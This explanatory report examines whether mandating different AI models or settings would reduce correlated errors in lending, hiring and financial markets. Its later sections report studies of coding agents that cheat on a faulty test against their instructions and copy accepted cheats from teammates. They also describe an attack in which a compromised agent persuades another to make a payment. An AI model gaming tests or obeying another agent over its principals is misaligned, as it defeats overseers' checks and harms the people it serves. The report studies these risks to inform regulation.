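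When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they had the same maker, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 points on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

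This trend would weaken the case for switching makers, but part of it may come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on over 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, which the study attributes to flaws in the test. Such flaws distort the results for good models most. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, they account for at most one in twenty of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 60%. They could account for two in five of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 95%, and other good models would share these.

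More strongly correlated errors can also do less harm. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong in 10% of cases. If two better models are each wrong 5% of the time and the second repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong in only 4%.

Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee that a user has two different models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If users were required to buy from several companies, those companies would need to disclose which base model they were selling.

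Begin and colleagues tested four small models from different makers, and their results suggest that mixing makers helps. Repeated runs of one model correlated at between 0.59 and 0.83, averaging 0.68, while models from different makers correlated at 0.40. At the lower correlation, ten agents count as about 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4, which is still few.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a much higher correlation for larger models and describes the three it tested as "a single oracle with noise". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the study gives for human forecasters.

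This figure is hard to use because of how the study measures errors. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so all three models' errors contain the same outcome. Two programs that each forecast a random number between 0 and 1 would also have correlated errors, even though their forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each random forecast has a variance of 0.083, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. The models did forecast better than random numbers would, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself show that they go wrong in the same way.

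The three models' average bias is better evidence. Each model overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If ten banks used these models to forecast defaults and the bias carried over, all ten would overestimate the risk of default, whichever maker's model they chose.

Kim and colleagues' hiring test has a similar problem. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and subtracted a human rating from each score. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. If the human rater misjudged a résumé, that mistake appears in every model's supposed error.

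Their simulated job market avoids subtracting a human rating. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all employers used one model, three quarters of applicants would get no interview, however many employers there were. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the models' rankings were unrelated. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but far less than unrelated rankings would have. Some of the excluded applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% is a rate of systemic rejection rather than error.

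Gorecki and Hardt found that the models were clearly similar but rarely all rejected the same person. This needn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because rejection by every decision-maker becomes rarer when there are more of them and when each accepts more people. Interviewing only a quarter of applicants is fairly strict.

Using models from different makers seems to help less when one option stands out. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, up to 76% of the first day's requests went to one of twenty carriers. Given the same carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same one. Dividing the 50 shippers among the three makers' models had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration. But choosing the same carrier isn't necessarily an error, since that carrier may have offered the best combination of price and reliability.

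### How much agreement is too much?

All of these studies compare the agreement between models with the agreement expected if the models were independent, and the result depends heavily on that baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

Their main objection is that some questions are harder than others. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats every wrong answer as equally likely. Suppose instead that each question has three wrong answers, and that one accounts for three quarters of all mistakes while the other two split the rest equally. Two unrelated models would then give the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both got wrong, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

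To allow for this, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. It estimates the chance that model j gets item i right as

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the total into a probability. For multiple-choice tests, they treated each answer as a separate item, so the estimates could reflect that a particular wrong answer is tempting. They then checked whether two models still agreed more than these estimates predicted.

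Accounting for question difficulty removed most of the excess agreement and changed some correlations from strongly positive to slightly negative. One could conclude that the models were never very alike, and that the same questions were just hard for all of them.

But the method uses the models themselves to determine which questions are hard, so if they all share a blind spot, it will classify the questions in it as difficult. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. When analysed alone, these models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlations among them reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. A group of similar models trained on census data showed the same pattern.

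They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement. So someone has to decide which kinds of agreement to expect before any calculation can show whether models agree too much. They recommend choosing a varied set of models, justifying the baseline from theory, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

The checks on the HELM models were inconclusive, because the models may have been too similar to reveal a shared blind spot. The results were clearer for the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which fell into two groups that neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects could explain. The groups matched where the models came from, such as a common developer or model family, so at least some of the similarity on that leaderboard seems to come from shared origins.

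The baseline matters for choosing a remedy. If Ana's case is hard because nobody has her rent records, ten different models will probably all misjudge her, and better data would help more than different settings. If one base model misjudges cases that others get right, changing the model could help. The baseline doesn't change the harm to Ana, who has no loan whether ten lenders refuse her because her case is hard for any model or because they all copied the same mistake. It also doesn't change what an insurer loses when many lenders are wrong together.

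A regulator can avoid much of the argument by comparing arrangements on the same cases. In Begin and colleagues' test, hard questions may explain all of the 0.40 correlation between different makers' models, but they can't explain the drop from 0.68 to 0.40, because both figures come from the same questions. To test a mandate this way, ten lenders could each adapt the same base model in their usual way and run it on the same past applicants, including some whom lenders had approved at random so that their repayment was known. The regulator would then count how many good borrowers all ten refused, and compare that count with those for the unadapted model and for ten models from different makers.

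## Whether different settings would prevent a system-wide crisis

Besides helping applicants like Ana, a configurability mandate might help prevent a system-wide crisis. The argument goes like this:

1. Institutions that share a model act alike under stress.
2. When institutions act alike, a shock they could have absorbed can become a crisis.
3. Different settings would make them act differently under stress.
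4. So a mandate to use different settings would lower the risk of a crisis.

Official warnings are mostly about institutions acting alike. There is much less evidence on whether different settings would stop institutions from doing so.

### Warnings and observed events

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how a crisis might start. A weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Firms that trade with advanced AI could build up similar positions and amplify a shock by reacting to it in the same way. If firms relied on a few AI providers, one provider's failure could disrupt the whole system.

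All of this is about what could happen. In April 2025, the Bank of England did not yet see autonomous AI trading models in widespread use, and it described AI in credit risk management as in its infancy. A year later, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), it was using simulations to study the risks, including herding, in which traders follow one another.

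Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, summarise a December 2025 report they wrote for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers. They explain that AI models estimate the risk of rare disasters poorly because they learn from the past. If many institutions use similar models and rely on the same low estimate, they may all rush to sell when they discover that it was wrong, even if no disaster has happened.

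The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a similar warning in November 2024. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) cites the warning and calls such official work largely descriptive.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has also warned about AI, but it stresses a different risk. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) questions whether AI investment is sustainable, and its *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* adds that companies are increasingly borrowing to fund it. If those companies can't repay, their lenders will lose money however they set up their own AI models.

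No known financial crisis has come from institutions sharing an AI model. The best-known precedent is from August 2007, when many hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models lost heavily in the same few days. The likely cause is that one or more large funds had to sell quickly and the others held similar shares. The episode supports the claim that acting alike is dangerous, but it weakens the case for requiring different settings, because these funds had built their models separately and still ended up with similar positions.

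### Do language models follow the crowd?

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes how Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. Lee worked on both papers. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. In an *information cascade*, traders ignore their own hints because of the earlier trades.

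| | Human professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that were part of a cascade | About 20% | 0–9% |

The models herded less than the professionals. When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models began to join profitable cascades, though they still passed up most of them. They also joined more unprofitable ones. So the amount of herding depends partly on the instructions, which each institution can write for itself.

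Hansen and Lee also swapped the colours of the hints, so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and restated the probabilities in full. About a quarter of all the models' decisions then became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. If a data supplier changed its colours in this way, many institutions' models could make this mistake on the same day without copying one another.

The experiment therefore tests only one reason for acting alike. Its traders had different private hints, so those who followed their own hints acted differently. If ten banks buy the same data and their models process it the same way, they will all get the same hint. If that hint is to sell, all ten will sell even though each follows its own.

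Traders that act alike don't always make a market unstable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports on simulated markets, some with one model and some with several. Prices usually stayed near the asset's real value, even though the models' final wealth was more alike than human traders' is. A bubble doesn't form if every trader values the asset correctly.

More variety among models might make such markets less stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that earlier experiments looked stable because they tested too few kinds of model. Different language models behaved very differently in its own markets of six traders over fifty periods. A mandate that moved some banks from a steady model to a speculative one would increase diversity but could still do harm.

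*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models share some human tendencies that destabilise markets, such as predicting that recent price trends will continue. It also found that prompts can easily change these tendencies, and it recommends putting safeguards in the prompts. But an instruction not to chase trends would probably do the most good if every bank used it, which is the opposite of what a mandate to differ would require.

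### How similar errors add up

Toledo and colleagues apply the common-shock floor, the risk that remains however many users there are, to funds' forecasts. If φ is the fraction of the forecasting error's variance that funds share, and σ is the standard deviation of one fund's error, the average error of a very large number of funds has a standard deviation of

σ√φ

Because of the square root, cutting φ from 0.8 to 0.2 only halves the typical error of the whole sector.

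Begin and colleagues' error correlations for language models give a rough idea of what a mandate could achieve, though they come from quiz questions, not financial forecasts. By this formula, giving copies of one model different roles would reduce the sector's typical error by 14%, and using models from different makers would reduce it by 23%. The 23% reduction would disappear if the replacement models' own errors were about 30% larger.

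In Toledo and colleagues' theory, similar models can steady markets in good times and amplify shocks in bad ones. When a country's economy is near its normal state, funds have good information about it, and their trading steadies the flow of money. As the economy moves away from normal, their information gets worse and the errors they share dominate. A regulator that judged similar models harmless in a calm year could therefore be wrong about their effect in the next crisis.

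They tested this with data on foreign investment in nineteen emerging stock markets from 2000 to 2024. They report that herding increased the outflows caused by US interest-rate shocks, but only when the VIX, a measure of expected swings in US share prices, was above 30.

This is weak evidence about AI. The study measures herding by how closely changes in each country's international banking positions followed the average across countries. That measure covers all kinds of investors, and most of the study period came before modern language models. The result also stops being statistically significant if the researchers leave out 2008–09 or define crises by calendar year, and it changes sign if they raise the VIX cut-off to 35.

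The sign of the main coefficient is a more basic problem. Toledo and colleagues define a positive shock as an unexpected loosening of US monetary policy, but the coefficient is negative. Taken literally, this means that herding in a crisis caused money to flow out after loosening and in after tightening, the opposite of their conclusion. Either they described the shock the wrong way round or the data contradict their theory.

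Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on these data. They describe model diversity as something like a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Each fund wants the model that performs best. A fund that picks a slightly worse but unusual model bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit of a more stable market goes to others. Funds will therefore choose too little diversity, and a regulator who only urges them to differ will achieve little.

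They accept that a good shared model can make prices more accurate in normal times, so diversity has a drawback. They don't claim to know how much diversity is worth having. They also warn regulators against imposing a standard risk model, because that would make firms' errors more alike.

The damage from similar errors also depends on the institutions' finances. A bank with little debt and plenty of cash can wait for prices to recover, while a heavily indebted one may have to sell. Cecchetti and colleagues consider new capital and liquidity requirements the most pressing task. They think adjusting existing tools will probably be enough to keep the system resilient, but that model uniformity may call for more fundamental changes.

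### Different selling thresholds

Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and each sells them all when the price has fallen by a set limit. If every fund has a limit of 10%, they all sell at once. One might expect a mandate to help by spreading the limits out, say at 5%, 6% and so on up to 14%. Whether it does depends on how far each sale pushes the price down:

| Initial fall in price | Further fall from each fund's sale | Total fall, all limits at 10% | Total fall, limits from 5% to 14% |
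|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 points | 5% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 11% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 1 point | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 1 point | 20% | 20% |

When each sale barely moves the price, spreading the limits out helps a little in a large shock, because only six of the ten funds sell. When each sale lowers the price by a full point, spreading them out makes a small shock much worse. A 5% fall triggers the fund with a 5% limit, its sale brings the total fall to 6%, and that triggers the next fund, and so on until all ten have sold. With identical limits, the same 5% fall would not have triggered any sales.

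The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in crowds in 1978. If people differ in how many others must be rioting before they join, and each person's number is slightly higher than the last, one person can start a riot that a crowd of identical people would not have joined.

A crisis is likely to look more like the bottom half of the table. In Qiu and Han's model of a market, each trade moves the price further when dealers already hold large positions, as they might after a wave of selling. So different thresholds may offer some protection in normal markets but cause a chain reaction in fragile ones.

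### Disagreement that disappears in a crisis

Qiu and Han fear that models with a shared representation could stop disagreeing under stress. Suppose, for example, that two banks' models turn market data into the same two signals, one for the economy and one for share prices. Bank A gives them final weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and bank B gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Economy | Share prices | Bank A's forecast | Bank B's forecast |
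|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | +1 | −1 | +0.2, so it buys | −0.2, so it sells |
| Crisis | −3 | −3 | −3, so it sells | −3, so it sells |

In the calm period, the signals point in different directions, so the weights determine what each bank does. In the crisis, both signals point down, and no pair of positive weights would make a bank buy. A regulator that compared the banks' forecasts in the calm period would conclude that their models were different enough.

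Qiu and Han suspect that varied attitudes to risk wouldn't help much either. Their traders take larger positions when prices have been steady. When prices start to swing, they all have to cut back, and traders whose models produce similar assessments of the market tend to do so at nearly the same time.

The draft proposes a good test of its hypothesis. It would compare two groups of traders whose forecasts differ by the same amount in calm periods, one group with similar representations and the other with different ones. If the hypothesis is right, the groups will behave alike until a shock arrives, and then the group with similar representations will sell together. The draft reports no results from this experiment or any of its other planned simulations.

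A bank with a different representation might see something in a crisis that the others miss, such as steady orders from long-term buyers. A different policy could also help if it applies specifically to crises. A pension fund that won't need its money for thirty years could tell its model to buy after a large fall in prices, while a fund whose investors can withdraw at any time could not safely do this. This difference comes from the funds' businesses, so a rule that merely required different settings would not create it.

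### Faults that spread between AI agents

So far, institutions have acted alike because they read the same news in the same way. AI agents can also pass faults to one another. Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the US Federal Reserve System, study both problems in a preliminary paper about groups of agents that share a foundation model. Their numbers are illustrative, so the results show how the risks work but not how large they are.

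Nagaraj and Lee begin with a fault in the shared model. Suppose each agent causes 0.15 units of harm in a normal period, and in 3% of periods the fault adds one unit to every agent's harm. Each agent's average harm is then 0.18. They focus on the worst 5% of periods. Three fifths of those periods contain the fault, so the average harm across them is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding more agents can't bring that average below 0.75.

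Different settings lower this figure only if they stop the fault from affecting some of the agents. If half the agents had a setting that avoided the fault, the figure would fall to 0.45. If every agent had its own threshold but the fault still affected them all equally, the figure would stay at 0.75.

Next, they consider a fault that spreads, such as an attack that uses one compromised agent to reach others. The important quantity is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent infects:

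β = number of links per agent × chance that the fault crosses a link

If β is below 1, an outbreak stays small. If it is above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible, and it reaches a share S of the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

With four links per agent and a 50% chance that a fault crosses each link, β is 2 and a large outbreak reaches 80% of the agents. If differences between their models cut that chance to 30%, β is 1.2 and the outbreak reaches 31%. At 20%, β is 0.8 and there is no large outbreak. A moderate difference between models can therefore help far more against a fault that spreads than against one that affects every agent at once.

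Dividing the agents into isolated groups also helps. With β at 2 and four equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most about 20% of all agents. An attacker who can start one in every group still reaches 80%.

An attack can also spread by persuasion. A compromised agent might tell another that a manager has approved a transfer, and the second agent makes the transfer with its own permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one. If each compromised agent infects 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, β is 1.2 and a large outbreak is possible, although neither route could sustain one alone. This assumes that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical fault; otherwise, the outbreak stays small.

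Using different models may do less to stop attackers from persuading agents, since an attacker can tailor a message to the task rather than the model. A setting that prevents agents from acting on another agent's word alone would be more useful, and it would work just as well if every bank used it.

### Cheating among coding agents

The clearest experimental evidence of behaviour spreading between agents comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write code, but one of the tests of the code was faulty, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade.

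When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights and instructions had not changed. An evaluator who tested each agent separately would have missed most of the problem.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

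Different models reacted very differently to a single accepted cheat:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5, tested in a similar setting, never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Replacing one of the models in the table with another would not give a user a safe model. Switching to Claude Opus 5.5 would have prevented the copying in this test, but that doesn't mean one company's models are safe in general. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

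All the agents in Vaid's networks used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a mixed network. Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives a rough estimate. If a share s of the agents never copies and the agents are mixed at random, β falls to β(1 − s). With β at 2, a large outbreak becomes impossible once half the agents are resistant. Using the resistant model for every agent would protect even better against this one problem, but any other weakness in that model would then affect all of them.

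Warnings reduced cheating without requiring any difference between the agents. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. Timing mattered a great deal, though. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated when the warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

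These were programming tasks with a deliberately faulty test, so the percentages don't apply to banks. But a similar mistake could happen in lending. If an automatic check approves a badly reasoned loan, other agents that can read the file may reason the same way because the loan was approved.

### Sharing risk without sharing a model

Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising result is that agents can share risk even if each uses a completely different model. Suppose ten banks have ten unrelated models, but each agent also responds to what the others do:

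harm from one agent = its own harm + λ × average harm from the others

Here λ measures how strongly agents respond to one another. Averaged over the whole group, this becomes

average harm = average own harm / (1 − λ)

In the paper's example, each agent's own harm averages 0.15, and λ is 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods when markets are under stress. Average harm is 0.17 in normal periods and 0.375 under stress. It more than doubles even though the agents share no model, data or prompt, because they all start to follow one another at the same time.

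The result requires λ to rise under stress. If λ were always 0.6, harm would be higher in every period but would not increase suddenly. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise a conjecture and know of no experiment that has tested it. They suggest repeating Hansen and Lee's trading experiment with less time to decide or with conflicting hints, to see whether the models herd more.

If the conjecture is right, a mandate that gave every bank a different model would leave this risk in place. Dividing the agents into groups that don't respond to one another would help. In the example, using sixteen groups removes about four fifths of the extra harm in the worst periods, but only if stress reaches each group independently. A market-wide panic reaches them all. A more direct remedy is to limit how far agents follow one another under stress, and every bank could use the same policy to do this.

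### Which settings would help with which shock

Some shocks, such as outages, have nothing to do with how a model makes decisions. During an outage, a bank needs a standby supplier or a manual procedure. If all the banks choose the same standby supplier, it may not be able to serve them all at once.

The installation date is the setting that matters for a bad update. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, agents can take an irreversible harmful action, such as sending a large payment. In 3% of periods, a shared fault raises each affected agent's chance of doing so from 1% to 50%. If the fault reaches every agent, the average harm in the worst 5% of periods is 0.304, where 1 means that every agent takes the action. If the fault is a bad update that reaches only one agent in ten before someone stops it, the average is 0.039 by their formula.

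Removing permissions that agents don't need helps against an attack. An agent that can't send large payments can't send one for an attacker, whichever model it runs on. This works even if every bank removes the same permissions, and several other settings in the table also work without banks having to differ from one another.

| Shock | Settings that would help | Settings that would do little | Do users have to differ from one another? |
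|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A standby supplier or manual procedure | Thresholds, policy or weights of the unavailable model | Only in their choice of standby |
| Bad update | Staggered installation dates | Thresholds, if the new version gives bad scores | Yes, in timing |
| Common attack | Fewer permissions; models on which the attack fails | Thresholds; different models, if the attack works by persuasion | Not in permissions, but yes in models |
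| Misread market | Different data or representations; policies written for a crisis | Different final weights on shared signals; different selling thresholds in a fragile market | Yes |
| Imitation | Limits on following other agents; early warnings | Different models that still copy one another | No |

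## Whether a legal duty is needed, and whether it could be enforced

If firms used different models or data, some system-wide failures would be less likely, but that alone doesn't justify a law. Firms might do this without one, because a lender that spots good borrowers whom its competitors refuse can make money from them. Theoretical work suggests that this incentive can be too weak.

### Why firms may all choose the same model

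Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and one applicant, Bea, would be worth 100 to either of them. Nobody else who applied would add anything. Each firm's own recruiters spot Bea's talent 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. A shared model spots it 80% of the time, but if it overlooks Bea, it does so for both firms. If both firms want to hire Bea, each has an even chance of getting her. On average, they gain:

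| | Firm B uses its recruiters | Firm B uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its recruiters | 42 each | A 36, B 56 |
| Firm A uses the shared model | A 56, B 36 | 40 each |

Firm A gains more by using the shared model, whatever firm B does. It gains 56 instead of 42 if B relies on its recruiters, and 40 instead of 36 if B also uses the model. The same is true for firm B, so both adopt the model and gain 40 each, although each would have gained 42 if neither had.

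Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theorem is a general version of this. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from imperfect rankings of all the candidates. They proved that, under fairly general conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms will adopt, even though this leaves them worse off in total.

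The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. In the example, it happens only if the model spots Bea between 75% and 84% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm would keep its recruiters, and above it, both firms gain from sharing.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) also studies firms' strategic adoption of algorithms. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total when everyone follows their own interest. In the example, the best total is 92, when only one firm uses the model, but self-interest leads both to use it, for a total of 80. The price of anarchy is therefore 92/80, or 1.15. A law could reach 92 only by making one firm do without the model, the better tool. That firm would gain 36 instead of 40, while its competitor would gain 56 instead of 40. Banning the model for both would treat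 them equally but raise the total only from 80 to 84.

With more users, the question is how many of them should give up the best model. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, works this out for farms that take fertiliser advice from a model. If many farms use the same model, its errors can make them all use too much fertiliser at once, which harms others too. Let r₁ and r₂ be the average squared errors of the best and second-best models, ρ the share of a model's error that all its users have in common, and λ the weight of the harm from errors adding up, compared with the farms' own losses. With many farms, moving some of them to the second-best model lowers the total loss if

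λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

If the second-best model's error is 10% larger, a quarter of each model's error is common to its users, and the two models' common errors are uncorrelated, moving farms helps only when λ is above 0.2. That threshold rises to 0.42 if the common errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.6 if the correlation is 0.9. If the correlation is above about 0.95, moving farms never helps.

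Belgaid applied the theory to five Moroccan cereal crops, with λ set at 20 and a limit on how much accuracy the farms could lose on average. The best mix left between 57% and 92% of farms on the most accurate model and lowered the modelled loss by 11% to 42%. Dividing the farms equally among three models exceeded that limit for every crop. Because λ and ρ are assumptions, these percentages are weak evidence about real farms. Still, a law requiring every user to differ from every other would go well beyond what this calculation supports.

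Firms can also become alike by being careful. *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) showed that when banks all spread their money over the same assets, each bank becomes safer but the banks can become more likely to fail together. Suppose two unrelated assets each have a 9% chance of losing 30% of their value and a 1% chance of losing 60%, and a bank fails if it loses at least 25% of its money.

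| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 2.8% |

A lender that buys three credit models and averages their scores will probably make fewer mistakes. But if every lender averages the same three, they will all make the remaining mistakes together. A supervisor who examined each lender separately would see the improvement but not the shared mistakes.

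### When banks could use their own models

Bank supervisors have about two decades of experience letting firms choose between a common model and their own. A bank must fund part of its lending with *capital*, its shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced two ways to decide how risky a loan is. The *standardised approach* fixes a risk weight for each type of loan. The *internal ratings-based approach* lets a bank estimate the risk with its own models if its supervisor gives permission.

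Even then, every bank puts its estimates into the same formula. For mortgages, it is

capital = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

PD is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank then loses. R, which the rules set at 0.15 for mortgages, measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. Φ is the normal distribution function. The formula gives the loss in a year so bad that it is expected once in a thousand years, minus the loss in an average year.

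Suppose a bank has £1 billion of mortgages and expects to lose 20% of the amount owed when a borrower defaults. If it estimates the probability of default at 1%, it needs about £20 million of capital. If it estimates the probability at 0.5%, it needs about £12.5 million. Using a model that gives the lower estimate therefore reduces the capital it needs by about £7.5 million, even though the loans are the same.

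For the Basel Committee's 2013 *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book*, 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. They ranked the borrowers similarly but disagreed about how risky the borrowers were overall. These differences could move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. So although the banks had built their own models, the result was close to a shared ranking with different thresholds. The borrowers were mostly governments, banks and large companies, about which a lot of information is public. Banks' models might differ more for people like Ana.

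*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016, revised 2022) compared German loans under the two approaches to examine how banks used this freedom. Banks' own estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported. Banks that had more to gain from understating the risk understated it more.

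The banks had separate models, but a common incentive pushed their errors in the same direction. This suggests that a mandate may not work if it only lets users choose their own configurations. Lenders have less incentive to underestimate risk in the models they use to approve loans, because they lose their own money if they do. A common incentive would return if the law made firms report a diversity score and penalised low scores.

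The Basel Committee withdrew some of this freedom in 2017. It set minimum values for some estimates and stopped banks from using their own LGD for large companies. It also added an *output floor*, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. Suppose the standardised approach requires £28 million of capital for the mortgages in the example, and the bank has no other business. The floor is then £20.3 million, and the bank needs that much whether it puts the PD at 1% or 0.5%. Both models lead to the same requirement, so the bank gains nothing from using the more optimistic one. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

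*Internal model cull to create 'perverse incentives'*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports a JP Morgan executive's argument that restricting internal models could cause herding by leading banks to invest in the same assets. This is plausible, because if the standard risk weights make an asset look safer than it is, every bank has a reason to buy it. For instance, EU rules gave a risk weight of zero to euro-area government bonds, including those of Greece, which later defaulted.

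But large banks also benefit directly from internal models. Behn and his co-authors found that the large German banks got lower capital requirements and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had no such models. A large bank that warns about herding is therefore also arguing for a rule that saves it money. Small banks gain from the opposite argument because the floor raises their large competitors' costs. Supervisors also gain, because the floor gives them figures they can compare between banks.

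### What a regulator would measure

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, May 2026) proposes that important financial institutions report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their other risk figures. It compares the ratio to limits on how much of a portfolio may be in one position, but doesn't give a formula.

The ratio would depend heavily on the formula used to calculate it. Suppose ten lenders each fine-tune the same foundation model, and their errors correlate at 0.70. Dividing the number of different fine-tuned models by the number of lenders gives 10/10, a perfect score. Dividing the effective number of lenders by the actual number gives 1.4/10, or 0.14.

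Meng and Chen suggest three ways to estimate how alike investment funds' models are. A regulator could check how much of the change in funds' portfolios follows a common pattern, how often funds trade in the same direction, or how similar their descriptions of their methods are. A fund could appear less similar on the last measure by rewriting its description. Trades are harder to fake, but funds can have good reasons to trade alike, so someone would have to decide how much agreement is normal. Meng and Chen put the similarity of trading algorithms at 0.45 in calm markets and 0.85 during the "flash crash" of May 2010. These figures are uncertain because most of their evidence comes from simulations, but a ratio measured in a calm year could still be too reassuring.

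A correlation can fall because lenders get worse, and so can H, the ratio of joint failures to those expected by chance. If each of the ten lenders added random noise to its scores that doubled its error variance, the correlation would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, and the ratio based on the effective number would rise from 0.14 to 0.24. Yet the variance of their average error would be 14% higher. The covariance of their errors would be a better target because it measures the part they share, which the noise would not change.

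Detecting other tricks would require inspecting live systems. A lender could run a distinctive model for the audit and switch back afterwards, or let its staff overrule that model whenever it disagreed with the vendor's standard one. It could also buy from two resellers of the same base model.

Any target for individual firms has a fairness problem, because each firm's result depends on what the others do. Suppose one of ten lenders builds a model so good that the other nine buy it. The first lender now has the same model as everyone else, although it changed nothing, and it would be odd to fine it for this. A limit for the whole market would avoid the problem, but the law would then have to decide which lenders must change when the market exceeds it.

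Meng and Chen also attribute to the Financial Stability Board a warning that overly prescriptive diversity mandates could make firms' algorithms more alike. The Board's November 2024 report does not contain this warning in its discussion of market correlations or in its recommendations. In the nearest passage, which concerns a different kind of rule, the Board says that models calibrated to similar risk management standards can make firms' risk assessments more alike. Meng and Chen themselves make much the same point about rules that require everyone to use the same risk models or pass the same stress tests.

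Their warning about diversity mandates could still be right. If a regulator approved only five models as different enough, firms that would otherwise have built their own might pick one of the five. But this is a conjecture and doesn't carry the Board's authority.

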